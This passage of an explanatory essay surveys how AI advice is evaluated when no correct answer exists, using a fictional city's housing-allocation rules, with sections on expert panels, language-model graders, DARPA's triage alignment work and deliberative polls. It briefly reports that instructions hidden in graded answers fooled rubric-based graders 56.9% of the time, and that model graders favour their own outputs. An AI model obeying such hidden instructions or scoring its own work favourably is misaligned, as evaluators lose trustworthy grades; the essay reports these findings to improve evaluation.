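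Researchers have found it harder to establish whether the weights improve the group's answer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early tests for scoring the method with its own formula and on the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues dealt with the second problem by setting the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies, but the scores still came from Cooke's formula. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) used a different score in simulations with eight experts. Simple performance weights clearly beat equal weights on new questions. But when the analysts chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the calibration questions, nearly all the weight went to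 one or two experts and most of the advantage disappeared.

The method needs questions with measurable answers, so it can help with the predictions in the housing memo but not with its value judgements. No calibration question can test whether preventing the worst harm matters more than permanently housing the most people. Suppose a budget analyst predicts tenancies very well and earns 80% of the weight on the forecast. If the evaluator applies the same 80% to the choice between rules A and B, the analyst's preference for B will nearly decide the matter, even though predicting tenancies well is no reason to give that preference more weight.

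### When the panel sees less than a practitioner would

Even experts who agree can make a poor reference standard if the evaluator gives them too little information. For *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent 11 months observing managers at a large American health care organisation as they tried out five AI tools, and conducted more than 40 interviews. The developers had reported impressive accuracy for every tool, but several did extremely badly in the trials.

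One tool judged from a mammogram whether a patient was likely to have breast cancer. To create the ground truth, its developers asked a panel of radiologists for a verdict on each image. The tool then beat every individual radiologist it was compared with. Managers were shocked to learn that the panel had seen only one mammogram per patient. The developers had given the panel and the tool the same image to make the comparison fair. A biopsy is the best check on such a diagnosis. Without one, radiologists compare many images taken over time, examine the patient and consider the family history. The test therefore showed how well the tool matched radiologists working without most of their usual evidence. The managers decided to build a new tool with better labels.

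Biopsies can check a breast cancer diagnosis, but Lebovitz and colleagues mention that experts have no single agreed way to check where the edge of a brain tumour lies. They also mention that a company hiring staff could define a good candidate as one who passes the interviews or as one who does well for years afterwards. The housing memo is even harder to evaluate, but the evaluator can still learn from the mammograms. Caseworkers who grade the memo in an afternoon, from the text alone, will do it without the visits, phone calls and second thoughts that go into their real decisions. Their scores measure how the memo reads to a caseworker, which may not match how well its advice would work in practice.

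### Does choosing the panel choose the verdict?

Critics of expert panels can object that whoever picks the members can determine the result. In the invented city, suppose every caseworker prefers a memo that recommends rule A and every budget analyst prefers one that recommends rule B. A panel of three caseworkers and two analysts will favour the first memo by three votes to two, while a panel of two caseworkers and three analysts will favour the second by the same margin. Dalkey pointed out that groups drawn at random from all qualified experts can be expected to reach similar answers, but that small advisory groups are probably never chosen that way. Jafari and colleagues add that relying on clinicians alone lets one group define a good answer, when patients, carers and community health workers may judge by other standards.

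Defenders of panels can reply that the evaluator doesn't have to announce a winner. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start grading, and then publishing the scores for each approach separately. A council might then read that the caseworkers accept a memo and the budget analysts reject it because it houses fewer people permanently. This shows the council which value judgement the decision depends on, which an average of 3.1 out of 5 would not, and its members can debate that judgement in public.

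Sometimes the make-up of the panel matters little. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) describes a test in which four raters compared consultations by an AI system and by human hearing specialists, all with simulated patients. The raters agreed only moderately on individual scores, and the AI system's lead ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points depending on the rater. But all four put the AI system ahead, and it stayed ahead whichever rater the researchers left out. The housing evaluator could run the same check on two AI systems. If caseworkers and budget analysts both score one system's memos higher, the city can prefer that system without settling which group is right about rule A.

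The reply works for some claims and not for others. A three-to-two split among five hand-picked people doesn't show how opinion divides among experts in general, so the evaluator should not report that 60% of experts favour the memo. The split does show that at least one informed person rejects the memo for a coherent reason. One expert is enough to establish that, and Jafari and colleagues describe their own result as proof that such disagreement exists. But a panel cannot show that a view exists if none of its members hold it. Leaving out each of five caseworkers in turn will not reveal what the man who has waited six years for a flat thinks of rule A. If the city invites only caseworkers, the evaluator may well report a unanimous verdict, and a council member would have to check the list of panellists to learn that no applicants were asked.

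## Language models as graders

Expert panels are slow and expensive. If the invented city wants to compare six AI systems on 200 variations of the housing question, somebody has to grade 1,200 memos. Many evaluators now give this job to a model grader, a language model that scores or ranks other models' answers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives cost and scalability as the reasons. Human graders also disagree with one another. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded every script on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average.

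### Scoring, choosing and judging a debate

Evaluators use model graders in three main ways. In pointwise grading, the model reads one memo and scores it, perhaps from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it reads two memos and picks the better one or declares a tie. Careful evaluators vary the order of the memos, because position often affects the model's choice. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the grader reads the transcript and picks a winner.

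Debate was first proposed as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, later studies tested whether a weaker judge can pick the correct answer when stronger models argue. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used human judges. Each judge first recorded whether a claim seemed true or false and how confident they were. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, citing sources, while the judge questioned either side. The judge then gave a final verdict.

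Those claims were factual, so researchers could compare the verdicts with the truth. A debate over whether rule A is better than rule B has no agreed answer to compare a verdict with. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and a model as the judge, and acknowledges that the judge's accuracy can't be measured with this design. It also found that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role, which is a serious problem if the city wants the arguments to decide the result.

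### Why matching the majority is a poor test

Before relying on a model grader, evaluators usually check it against people. They collect several human ratings of each answer, combine them into a single "gold label", often the majority's verdict, and count how often the model's verdict matches it. Like averaging experts' scores, this method fails when the raters disagree about values, because a majority label leaves out the minority's view.

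In the earlier test on 100 pairs of applicants, rules A and B agree on 60. If three supporters of A and two supporters of B choose an applicant from every pair, and the evaluator uses the majority's choice as the label, the label will always follow rule A. A model that always applies rule A will match the label 100% of the time, while each supporter of B will match it 60% of the time. The evaluator could then report that the model outperforms two of the five humans, even though the model only applies the same rule as the other three.

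Something similar happens with real raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined grades for summaries of computer code and for the notes programmers attach to their changes. Where the human raters disagreed, comparing model graders with a pooled label often made them appear to match or surpass humans. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that the usual way of testing graders can lead an evaluator to choose one that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by methods that allow for disagreement.

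Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which the grading regulation did not cover some points and three examiners interpreted it differently. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's interpretation. None reproduced the minority's interpretation, although it was defensible. Where several grades are defensible, Nagl recommends accepting any of them. The city could also check the model separately against the caseworkers and the budget analysts.

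### The No-Consensus Benchmark

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested model graders on questions chosen because people disagree about them. Its No-Consensus Benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets, in seven categories: moral dilemmas, disputed causes, ambiguous language, unsolved scientific questions, personal tastes, controversial issues and cultural norms. Examples include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and whether one patient should undergo a procedure that causes paraplegia in order to save four others from it. Every question has two opposing answers. Where records of people's answers existed, the researchers generally kept only questions on which neither answer had received more than 70% of responses.

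Five models took on each role. When answering, a model could choose a side or call the question debatable. When grading, it read two answers by another copy of itself, one for each side and each up to 100 words long. It either scored them separately or compared them, with ties allowed. In the debates, two copies argued for three rounds and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers counted a model as neutral when it called a question debatable, gave both sides the same score or declared a tie. The table averages the models' results over the ten datasets, weighting each dataset equally.

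| Model | Neutral when answering | Neutral when scoring separately | Neutral when choosing between two | Neutral when judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | under 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | under 1% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |

Every model took sides far more often when it chose between two answers than when it answered the question itself. The results were less consistent across models when they scored answers or judged debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave equal scores about as often as it had given neutral answers, and the smaller Llama model stayed fairly neutral when judging debates. The public controversies, such as whether protections for young undocumented immigrants are good for America, are probably the questions closest to the housing case. GPT-4o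 was neutral on 94% of these when answering, 28% when judging a debate and 18% when choosing between two answers.

The high neutrality rates for answering depend partly on the prompt. When Radharapu and colleagues removed the explicit neutral option, GPT-4o's average neutrality over nine of the datasets fell from 71% to 38%. The lack of a neutral option does not explain why GPT-4o took sides as a grader, because the instructions for pairwise grading allowed a tie.

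Very short answers had the opposite effect. When GPT-4o compared a bare "yes" with a bare "no" on questions of taste, it declared a tie 99% of the time, versus 22% for full answers. In separate scoring, it gave nearly all the one-word answers the lowest mark because they were unhelpful, so these ties are little evidence that it sees merit in both positions.

A win is also hard to interpret. In the transcripts, graders rewarded reasoning and presentation, and in separate scoring the winning and losing sides were only about one point apart. Pairwise grading can turn a gap that small into a clear victory. Other verdicts look more like value judgements, since the models often favoured saving the greater number in moral dilemmas. A grader with that habit might well prefer a housing memo that recommends rule B, and a city that saw only the final ranking would not know whether the memo won because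 of its values or its writing.

Radharapu and colleagues also swapped the debaters and found that each judge declared ties about as often as before. They conclude that a judge tends to keep its initial stance regardless of who is arguing. The tie rates don't fully support this conclusion, because a judge could change sides on many questions and still declare ties just as often.

The five models are old, and these percentages will not carry over to current ones. But the city can run the same test on any grader by giving it pairs of memos for rules A and B that the panel considers equally well argued. Neutrality is undesirable if the council has already adopted rule A, because a grader that treats A and B as equally acceptable then fails to apply the council's decision.

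### Favouring their own answers

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on material closer to a council memo. The researchers took 493 recommendations and their supporting evidence from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Three models wrote new recommendations from the same evidence, and the researchers measured how closely these matched the originals.

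Metrics based on shared words gave low scores. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words two texts share, averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three model graders gave average scores between 1.7 and 2.6 out of 3 for factual agreement. Both results could be right, because two recommendations can call for the same action in different words. But no metric correlated above 0.5 with human experts' ratings, and ROUGE-L tended to correlate with those ratings more strongly than two of the model graders did.

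The experts also rated GPT-4o's recommendations higher for relevance to the evidence (about 2.8 out of 3) than for agreement with the official recommendation (about 2.5). A sensible proposal can differ from the one an agency adopted, and a grader that scores proposals by how well they match the adopted one will mark it down.

Edwards and colleagues report that the graders built on GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ favoured their own outputs, a tendency known as self-preference. The average scores are weak evidence of this. When the writing models had no worked example, the GPT-4o grader scored its own recommendations only 0.02 points higher on average than Cohere's, and when they had one, it scored Cohere's higher. A model might also score its own answers higher because they are better.

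*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this second problem by comparing the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the rank outside models give the same answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the outside models did, and seven still did so without the rubric. Hiding the models' names barely reduced the bias. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, so the city should choose a grader from a different family than any system it is testing.

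Language models can favor their own answers even when they grade against objective criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check. A grader could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that had failed a criterion if the answer was its own. On the medical test HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several graders reduced the bias but did not remove it.

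### Compressed scores and long answers

Model graders can use too little of the scoring scale, regardless of whose answer they are grading. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) asked six models to reconstruct the official reasons for 15 Romanian law proposals. A model grader compared the 450 results with the official memoranda on scales from 1 to 5 and never gave a score below 3. It gave one of the six models, Llama 3.3 70B, exactly 4 for coverage of the official arguments in 97% of cases, which makes it nearly impossible to tell that model's better answers from its worse ones.

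Longer answers also received higher scores, with a correlation of 0.56 between length and overall closeness to the memorandum. They may have covered more of the official reasoning, or the grader may have rewarded length itself. Neither explanation can be ruled out, because the study had no human graders and its automatic measure of similarity in meaning was almost uncorrelated with the grader's scores (−0.04).

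Lucau and Voicu use the term "cascading bounded rationality" for the way limits of knowledge and time add up. For example, a model invents an article number, a grader without expertise in Romanian law misses the error, and a legislator has no time to look the number up. People can also exploit a grader's limits. Nagl reports that attacks using instructions hidden in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time, on average, across graders that used rubrics.

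### Where a task-specific rubric helps

Evaluators can reduce some of these problems by telling the grader exactly what to look for. Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between model and human graders more than anything else does. On German criminal-law exams, adding a sample solution and a grading scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. On public-law exams, agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.91. However, the same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1. Generic criteria, such as overall correctness, did much worse in several legal studies unless the grader also had a reference answer.

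A grader's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of its rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a study in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved graders' accuracy by an average of 27%. In another study it cites, poor rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% with no rubric.

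A language model can grade badly even with a good rubric. Nagl describes a Polish study in which the grader had the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, although the committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed them for fundamental errors.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines which criteria cause problems. Two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, checked reports by three AI research systems on 65 questions, making 2,793 pairs of yes-or-no judgements. The graders agreed on 78.5% of the pairs (kappa = 0.53).

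| Kind of criterion | How often the two graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| Critical analysis, such as weighing strengths and limitations | 27.9% |
| All criteria together | 21.5% |
| Listing the required items | 14.8% |
| Depth | 14.3% |

The researchers sorted the criteria by keywords, and the last two groups are small, so the differences are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that graders have more trouble with the parts of a housing memo that weigh one rule against another. Graders can also have trouble with partial credit. In a separate test on chemistry exams, a grader tended to accept partial explanations that the human marker had rejected. On one such criterion, it agreed with the marker less often than chance would predict.

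The two graders agreed moderately on single criteria, but they ranked the three research systems in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions. Averaged over all questions, both put Gemini's system first and OpenAI's second, but the gap was statistically significant only when Claude graded. Rao and Callison-Burch caution that "consistency cannot establish construct validity".

Pairwise comparison sometimes does better than a rubric. In JudgmentBench, a legal test that both reviews discuss, practising attorneys graded answers that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for the attorneys' pairwise choices and 0.15 for their rubric scores. For a GPT-5.4 grader, it was 0.38 for pairwise choices and 0.20 for rubric scores. The researchers could calculate these correlations because they had set the correct order themselves.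 The city could use pairwise grading in the same way to separate careful memos for rule A from careless ones, but it would have no correct order for checking a comparison between a careful memo for A and a careful memo for B.

### Who sets the weights

Chen and colleagues observe that a rubric has no anchor when a task allows many valid answers, because nobody can derive the criteria from a correct one. Suppose the city's rubric has three criteria. The memo must state the eligibility rules correctly, explain what will happen to the applicants at greatest risk, and forecast how many tenants will still have a home in two years. One memo meets the first and second criteria, and another meets the first and third. If every criterion is simply met or not met, the score is

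score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

With weights of 1, 3 and 1, the first memo scores 4/5 and the second 2/5. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the scores are reversed. The grader checks every criterion correctly in both cases, so the ranking depends only on whether the rubric's author cares more about the applicants at greatest risk or about lasting tenancies.

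A model grader can do much of the checking, such as comparing the memo's figures with the city's records, looking for the required forecast and noting whether the memo gives the case for each rule, while people review a sample of its verdicts. The evaluator can then recalculate the ranking under several sets of weights to show the council how much the weights affect it. A model can also propose weights, but the nurse who favours A and the budget officer who favours B would have no more reason to accept its choice than each other's.

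## Comparing AI choices with those of chosen decision-makers

If nobody can agree on the weights, the city could use those of someone it already trusts. Suppose a senior caseworker has allocated housing for years and the council is happy with the results. The evaluator could score an AI system by how closely its choices match the caseworker's.

Much of the research on this idea comes from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, which announced its In the Moment programme in March 2022. The programme's main test case is battlefield triage, where medics decide whom to treat first and experienced medics often disagree. The call for research proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), describes such decisions as having no ground truth.

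DARPA wanted to evaluate algorithms' decisions with a method from medical imaging, according to its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the algorithm's outline falls within that range, they call the algorithm comparable to a human.

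The programme's eventual aim is systems that make triage decisions with no human involved, which goes beyond decision support. But evaluators can also use its method of measuring how closely an AI's choices match those of chosen decision-makers to assess AI advice.

### From a person's choices to an alignment score

Researchers begin by identifying decision-maker attributes, measurable tendencies in someone's choices such as risk aversion. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* describes them as whatever shapes an expert's difficult decisions apart from competence and expertise. A good match on attributes therefore does not measure a system's medical knowledge. According to the same document, no standard set of attributes exists, and DARPA is still looking for ones that predict trust.

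To measure the attributes, researchers give people scenarios with questions called probes. Most probes require a choice between a few options. The people form a reference pool, which DARPA expected to be small, perhaps three to five trusted experts. They answer separately and do not have to agree. Each person's answers give them a position on each attribute, and these positions form a distribution.

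Developers then steer an AI system towards a target, either the pool or one person. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a method in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target. The system answers the same kind of probes as the people did, and an alignment score, normally from 0 to 1, summarises how close its answers came to the target.

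In the invented city, rules A and B favour different applicants in 40 of the 100 test pairs. Suppose the senior caseworker picks rule A's applicant in 32 of those 40, which gives a score of 0.8 for favouring the vulnerable. A budget analyst picks rule A's applicant in 8, for a score of 0.2, and the AI system in 30, for a score of 0.75. If the evaluator defines alignment as 1 minus the gap between two scores, the system's alignment is 0.95 with the caseworker and 0.45 with the analyst.

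The last step is to ask people whether they would let the system decide for them. DARPA defines trust as this willingness to delegate. In the original plan, triage professionals would see decisions made by an aligned system, an unaligned system and a human, without knowing which was which. They would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

### The 2024 triage dataset and its successors

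*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents an early dataset from the programme, with 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes.

| Attribute | What someone who scores high tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when that wastes time or effort | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat patients alike, whatever their group or past actions | 6 |
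| Risk aversion | Prefer the option with the less uncertain outcome | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people | 21 |

Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the options as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. A model's alignment accuracy is the share of scenarios in which it picks the option that fits the target. This share is calculated for each attribute and then averaged across attributes, so the three protocol scenarios together count as much as the 21 on utilitarianism.

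To steer a model, Hu and colleagues put a description of the target in the prompt and collected five answers. They then collected five more with the opposite description and counted each as a vote against the answer it gave. Without steering, Llama 2 13B matched high targets 49% of the time and low targets 51%. With steering, it reached 83% and 86%. These models are long out of date, but the result showed that a prompt could shift a model's choices in either direction. The targets were only "high" and "low", so the study did not test whether a model could match a real medic.

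In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) corrected frequent labelling errors in the dataset and expanded it to 200 cases. Models matched high targets much better than low ones. When GPT-4o answered directly, it matched 88% of the high targets and 22% of the low ones. The DecisionFlow method has the model list the relevant features of each option, weight them, discard the trivial ones and choose the option with the highest total. This raised GPT-4o's score on low targets to 68% and left its score on high targets at about 90%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the target. Low fairness, for instance, means favouring friends or people of high status, and many patients would prefer a model that did not imitate it.

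*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4, GPT-5 and an older kind of system that looks up similar past cases. Each system chose among four insurance plans on behalf of three invented customers, Chad, Brie and Alex, who differed only in their tolerance for risk. All three systems matched the customers about equally well, with the older system slightly ahead for Brie, the moderate one. A neural network had estimated how much risk tolerance each plan implied, so the study measured agreement with those estimates of what a cautious or daring customer would choose.

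### Would people hand over the decision?

DARPA chose a separate contractor, CACI, to run the evaluation and barred it from also developing the technology. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) lists Kitware and Parallax as the builders of the decision-making systems. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the CACI team's results. Its co-authors include employees of Kitware and another developer, so the evaluation is only partly independent.

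The team tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, on four attributes: favouring patients who were not to blame for the situation, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with current ones. The participants rated how much they trusted AI systems whose decisions matched their own to varying degrees. Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. Squaring these figures suggests that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust.

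When participants had to choose between an aligned system and an unaligned baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible, since a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice. The 85% matches the target that Kitware reports for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. Participants could prefer one system without being willing to use either, so the figure does not show how many medics would let an AI system run triage.

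Contractors' accounts are also favourable. Kitware says that its systems beat the baselines and earned higher trust ratings in the first phase, but it doesn't give the ratings. In a study by the contractor SoarTech and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, 263 civilians judged an AI system's triage decisions (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*). The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the system made the same choice as the participant. Explanations seemed to help mainly when people already agreed with the system.

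None of the 263 participants had any medical training. They had no good way of knowing whether the system's decisions would save lives, and their own choices were no guide, yet they trusted the system more when it agreed with them. Willingness to delegate therefore does not measure whether advice deserves to be followed, though the city can use it to gauge whether caseworkers are likely to use a system.

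British researchers have since repeated the exercise with military medics. In October 2025, participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Withholding this separated their reaction to the decisions from their feelings about AI, although medics in the field would presumably know they were delegating to AI. The announcement, published in March 2026, gives no results.

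It is also unclear whether answers to written scenarios predict what people do under pressure. DARPA's *In the Moment* lists virtual-reality tests among the programme's goals for this reason. McVay and colleagues report that the attribute scores predicted behaviour in such a test, including the order in which participants treated patients.

### Homeless households in St. Louis

The city's evaluator could use an institution as the standard instead of a person. *Street-Level AI* did this with records of homeless households in St. Louis, comparing language models' rankings with two official scores and with the households that received intensive help, such as supportive housing. One of the scores, the VI-SPDAT, comes from a questionnaire about housing history, health and social support. Over a thousand North American communities have used it. The other score measures risk and medical frailty.

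To protect privacy, the researchers used only two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, which could run on their own computers. Each model read the questionnaire answers of two households at a time and chose which household to prioritise. The researchers did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, turned the choices into a full ranking, and repeated the whole process. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

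| Group | Model | First run with second run | First run with VI-SPDAT | Second run with VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | Llama | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 698 families | Llama | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 561 young people | Llama | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Correlations with the frailty score were just as weak, from −0.03 to 0.16. Noise explains some of this weakness, because a ranking that changes from run to run cannot closely match any fixed standard. If the changes are random, its correlation with the standard can be at most about the square root of the correlation between runs. For Llama and the families, that limit is roughly 0.36, but the actual figures were below zero, so noise does not explain all of the weakness.

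The prompt may partly explain a negative correlation with a vulnerability score. It asked which household to prioritise without explaining the official scores, so a model could recognise vulnerability but give priority to something else. In a separate test, the researchers gave eight models ten pairs of households that an earlier study had shown to 458 members of the public. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of returning to homelessness, seven mostly favoured the lower-risk household, which is closer to rule B than to rule A, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk one. Members of the public had also split between these two preferences.

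The comparison with actual allocations gave different results. The researchers calculated the chance that a ranking places a household that received intensive help above one that did not, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT reached 69%, the frailty score 60%, Llama about 62% and DeepSeek about 52%. For families and young people, every ranking was between 50% and 57%. Llama therefore predicted the decisions about single adults roughly as well as the frailty score did, even though it hardly agreed with that score. An evaluator using only one of these standards would have concluded that Llama was either useless or about as good as an official tool.

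Both standards are imperfect measures of good judgement. Critics say that the VI-SPDAT is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. Who gets help also depends on which homes are free that week. Earlier research in the same city found that caseworkers with discretion sometimes chose less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from intensive help. The two models are also very small compared with current ones, so the study is a better guide to running such a comparison than to how today's systems would perform.

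### Judging from a perspective the model is given

A fairer test would tell the model whose priorities to apply. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can apply priorities they are given. It contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas from fields such as medicine, business and journalism, with 11 character descriptions written for each (3,795 in all). The model had to say whether the character would find a given action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

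Although the dilemmas have no answer key, these questions have one that records what follows from the description. Three students who had not seen the intended answers agreed on them almost perfectly. In the invented city, the evaluator could likewise describe a council member who cares most about preventing deaths this winter and ask which rule that member would choose.

GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, among the best models, both scored 95% when a character felt the pull of both sides but put one first. When the character valued both sides equally, the correct answer was "ambiguous", and GPT-5 scored 24% and Claude 4 Sonnet 51%. An older Mistral model had the highest score of the 14 models on these cases, at 63%. Newer models may do better, but a city should check, because a model that fails on these cases would give a confident recommendation to a council member who is torn between A and B and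 needs to hear about the conflict.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that models struggle when a character's values change. Accuracy averaged 43 points lower on questions about the character's current view than on questions about the earlier one. In that test, however, the character always ended up undecided, so the drop may come from the same difficulty with ambivalence. In another set, where the character met a challenge but kept the original view, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek 3.1 lost only 4 to 5 points.

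Across value pairs and models, steering towards one value tended to be less successful when the model initially had a stronger preference for the other, though the correlation was modest (−0.24) and did not hold within every model family. Models were also more accurate when asked what the character would think than when asked to answer in the first person, so an evaluator should probably ask "What would this caseworker choose?" rather than say "You are the caseworker".

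### Does matching a trusted person make advice good?

Even if a system passes all these tests and chooses just as the senior caseworker would, the city still has to ask whether the caseworker chooses well. One attribute McVay and colleagues measured was favouring one's own unit. A system that copied a medic with this tendency would score high on alignment and probably win the medic's trust, but wounded soldiers from other units would wait longer. A housing system that reproduced the VI-SPDAT perfectly would also reproduce its biases. An alignment score cannot reveal such biases, because it only measures how closely the system matches the chosen person or institution.

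The attributes may also miss the person's reasons. The caseworker departed from rule A in 8 of the 40 pairs, perhaps each time because the other applicant had small children. Another AI system could depart from rule A in 8 different pairs for no discernible reason. Both would score 0.8, so their alignment would be a perfect 1, yet they would disagree about 16 of the 40 pairs. The evaluator can catch this by also reporting agreement on individual choices and by adding pairs that separate the likely reasons. But the list of possible reasons is open-ended, and researchers can measure only the attributes they think of.

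Someone then has to choose the decision-maker. The choice is fairly easy in DARPA's example of a military hospital, where the commander has the authority to make triage decisions and would probably answer for those made by any autonomous system. In its other example, a group of carefully chosen experts becomes the standard for the entire force, so whoever chooses the group sets the policy. The city is closer to this second case. Its senior caseworker has experience, but no one elected the caseworker to decide between need and benefit, and people disagree about whose preferences should count.

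A close match suits a commander who delegates a decision and wants it made as they would have made it, but it can make advice less useful. A council member who already favours rule A learns little from a system tuned to favour it too. The city would learn more by running the system with both the caseworker's and the analyst's profiles, which would show where their priorities lead to different choices. McVay and colleagues suggest future research on helping decision-makers understand such trade-offs.

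An advantage of this approach is that it makes the standard explicit. An unsteered model also has leanings, as the St. Louis pairs showed, but nobody at the city chose them or can defend them. When a model is reported to have an alignment score of 0.95 with a named caseworker on 40 published pairs, people can examine that claim. An applicant who loses out can ask why the caseworker passes over people in the same position, and if the answer is poor, the council can choose a different target.

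## Deliberation as a standard

The council could also take the views of the city's residents as its target. An ordinary opinion poll would collect these views cheaply, but most residents have probably never thought about how to ration supportive housing, and their answers could depend on the wording of the questions. Supporters of deliberative democracy propose a more demanding target, the views residents would hold after learning about the problem and discussing it with people who disagree.

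Such a judgement can stand in for a correct answer because of how people reach it. The nurse who favours rule A and the budget officer who favours rule B may never agree on the right rule, but they might agree in advance on a fair way to consult the public. If the public then prefers rule B, the nurse can still think the public is mistaken, but can no longer dismiss the result as one official's opinion. The judgement is still a reference standard rather than a correct answer, because a second, equally fair panel could reach a different one.

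Public consultation has already changed how Americans ration donated kidneys, another scarce good. In the early 2000s, the allocation system took account of time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, much like rules C and B. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, critics asked whether this was fair to older patients and to those in urgent need. In a process that took 20 years, many rounds of consultation led to a new formula that weighed ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

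### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll is a faster and more standardised way to consult the public. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 such polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). One of the best known is America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters in 2019. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) describes how it worked.

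The organisers begin with a random sample, so that the participants resemble the population and no campaign can fill the event with its supporters. For America in One Room, the research organisation NORC sampled home addresses. Participants answer a survey, then receive briefing materials that the organisers have vetted for balance. They discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups, where a moderator makes sure everyone has a chance to speak, and they question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they answer the survey again without seeing their earlier answers.

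The result is two sets of opinions on each proposal, one from before the deliberation and one from after. Participants do not have to agree on anything.

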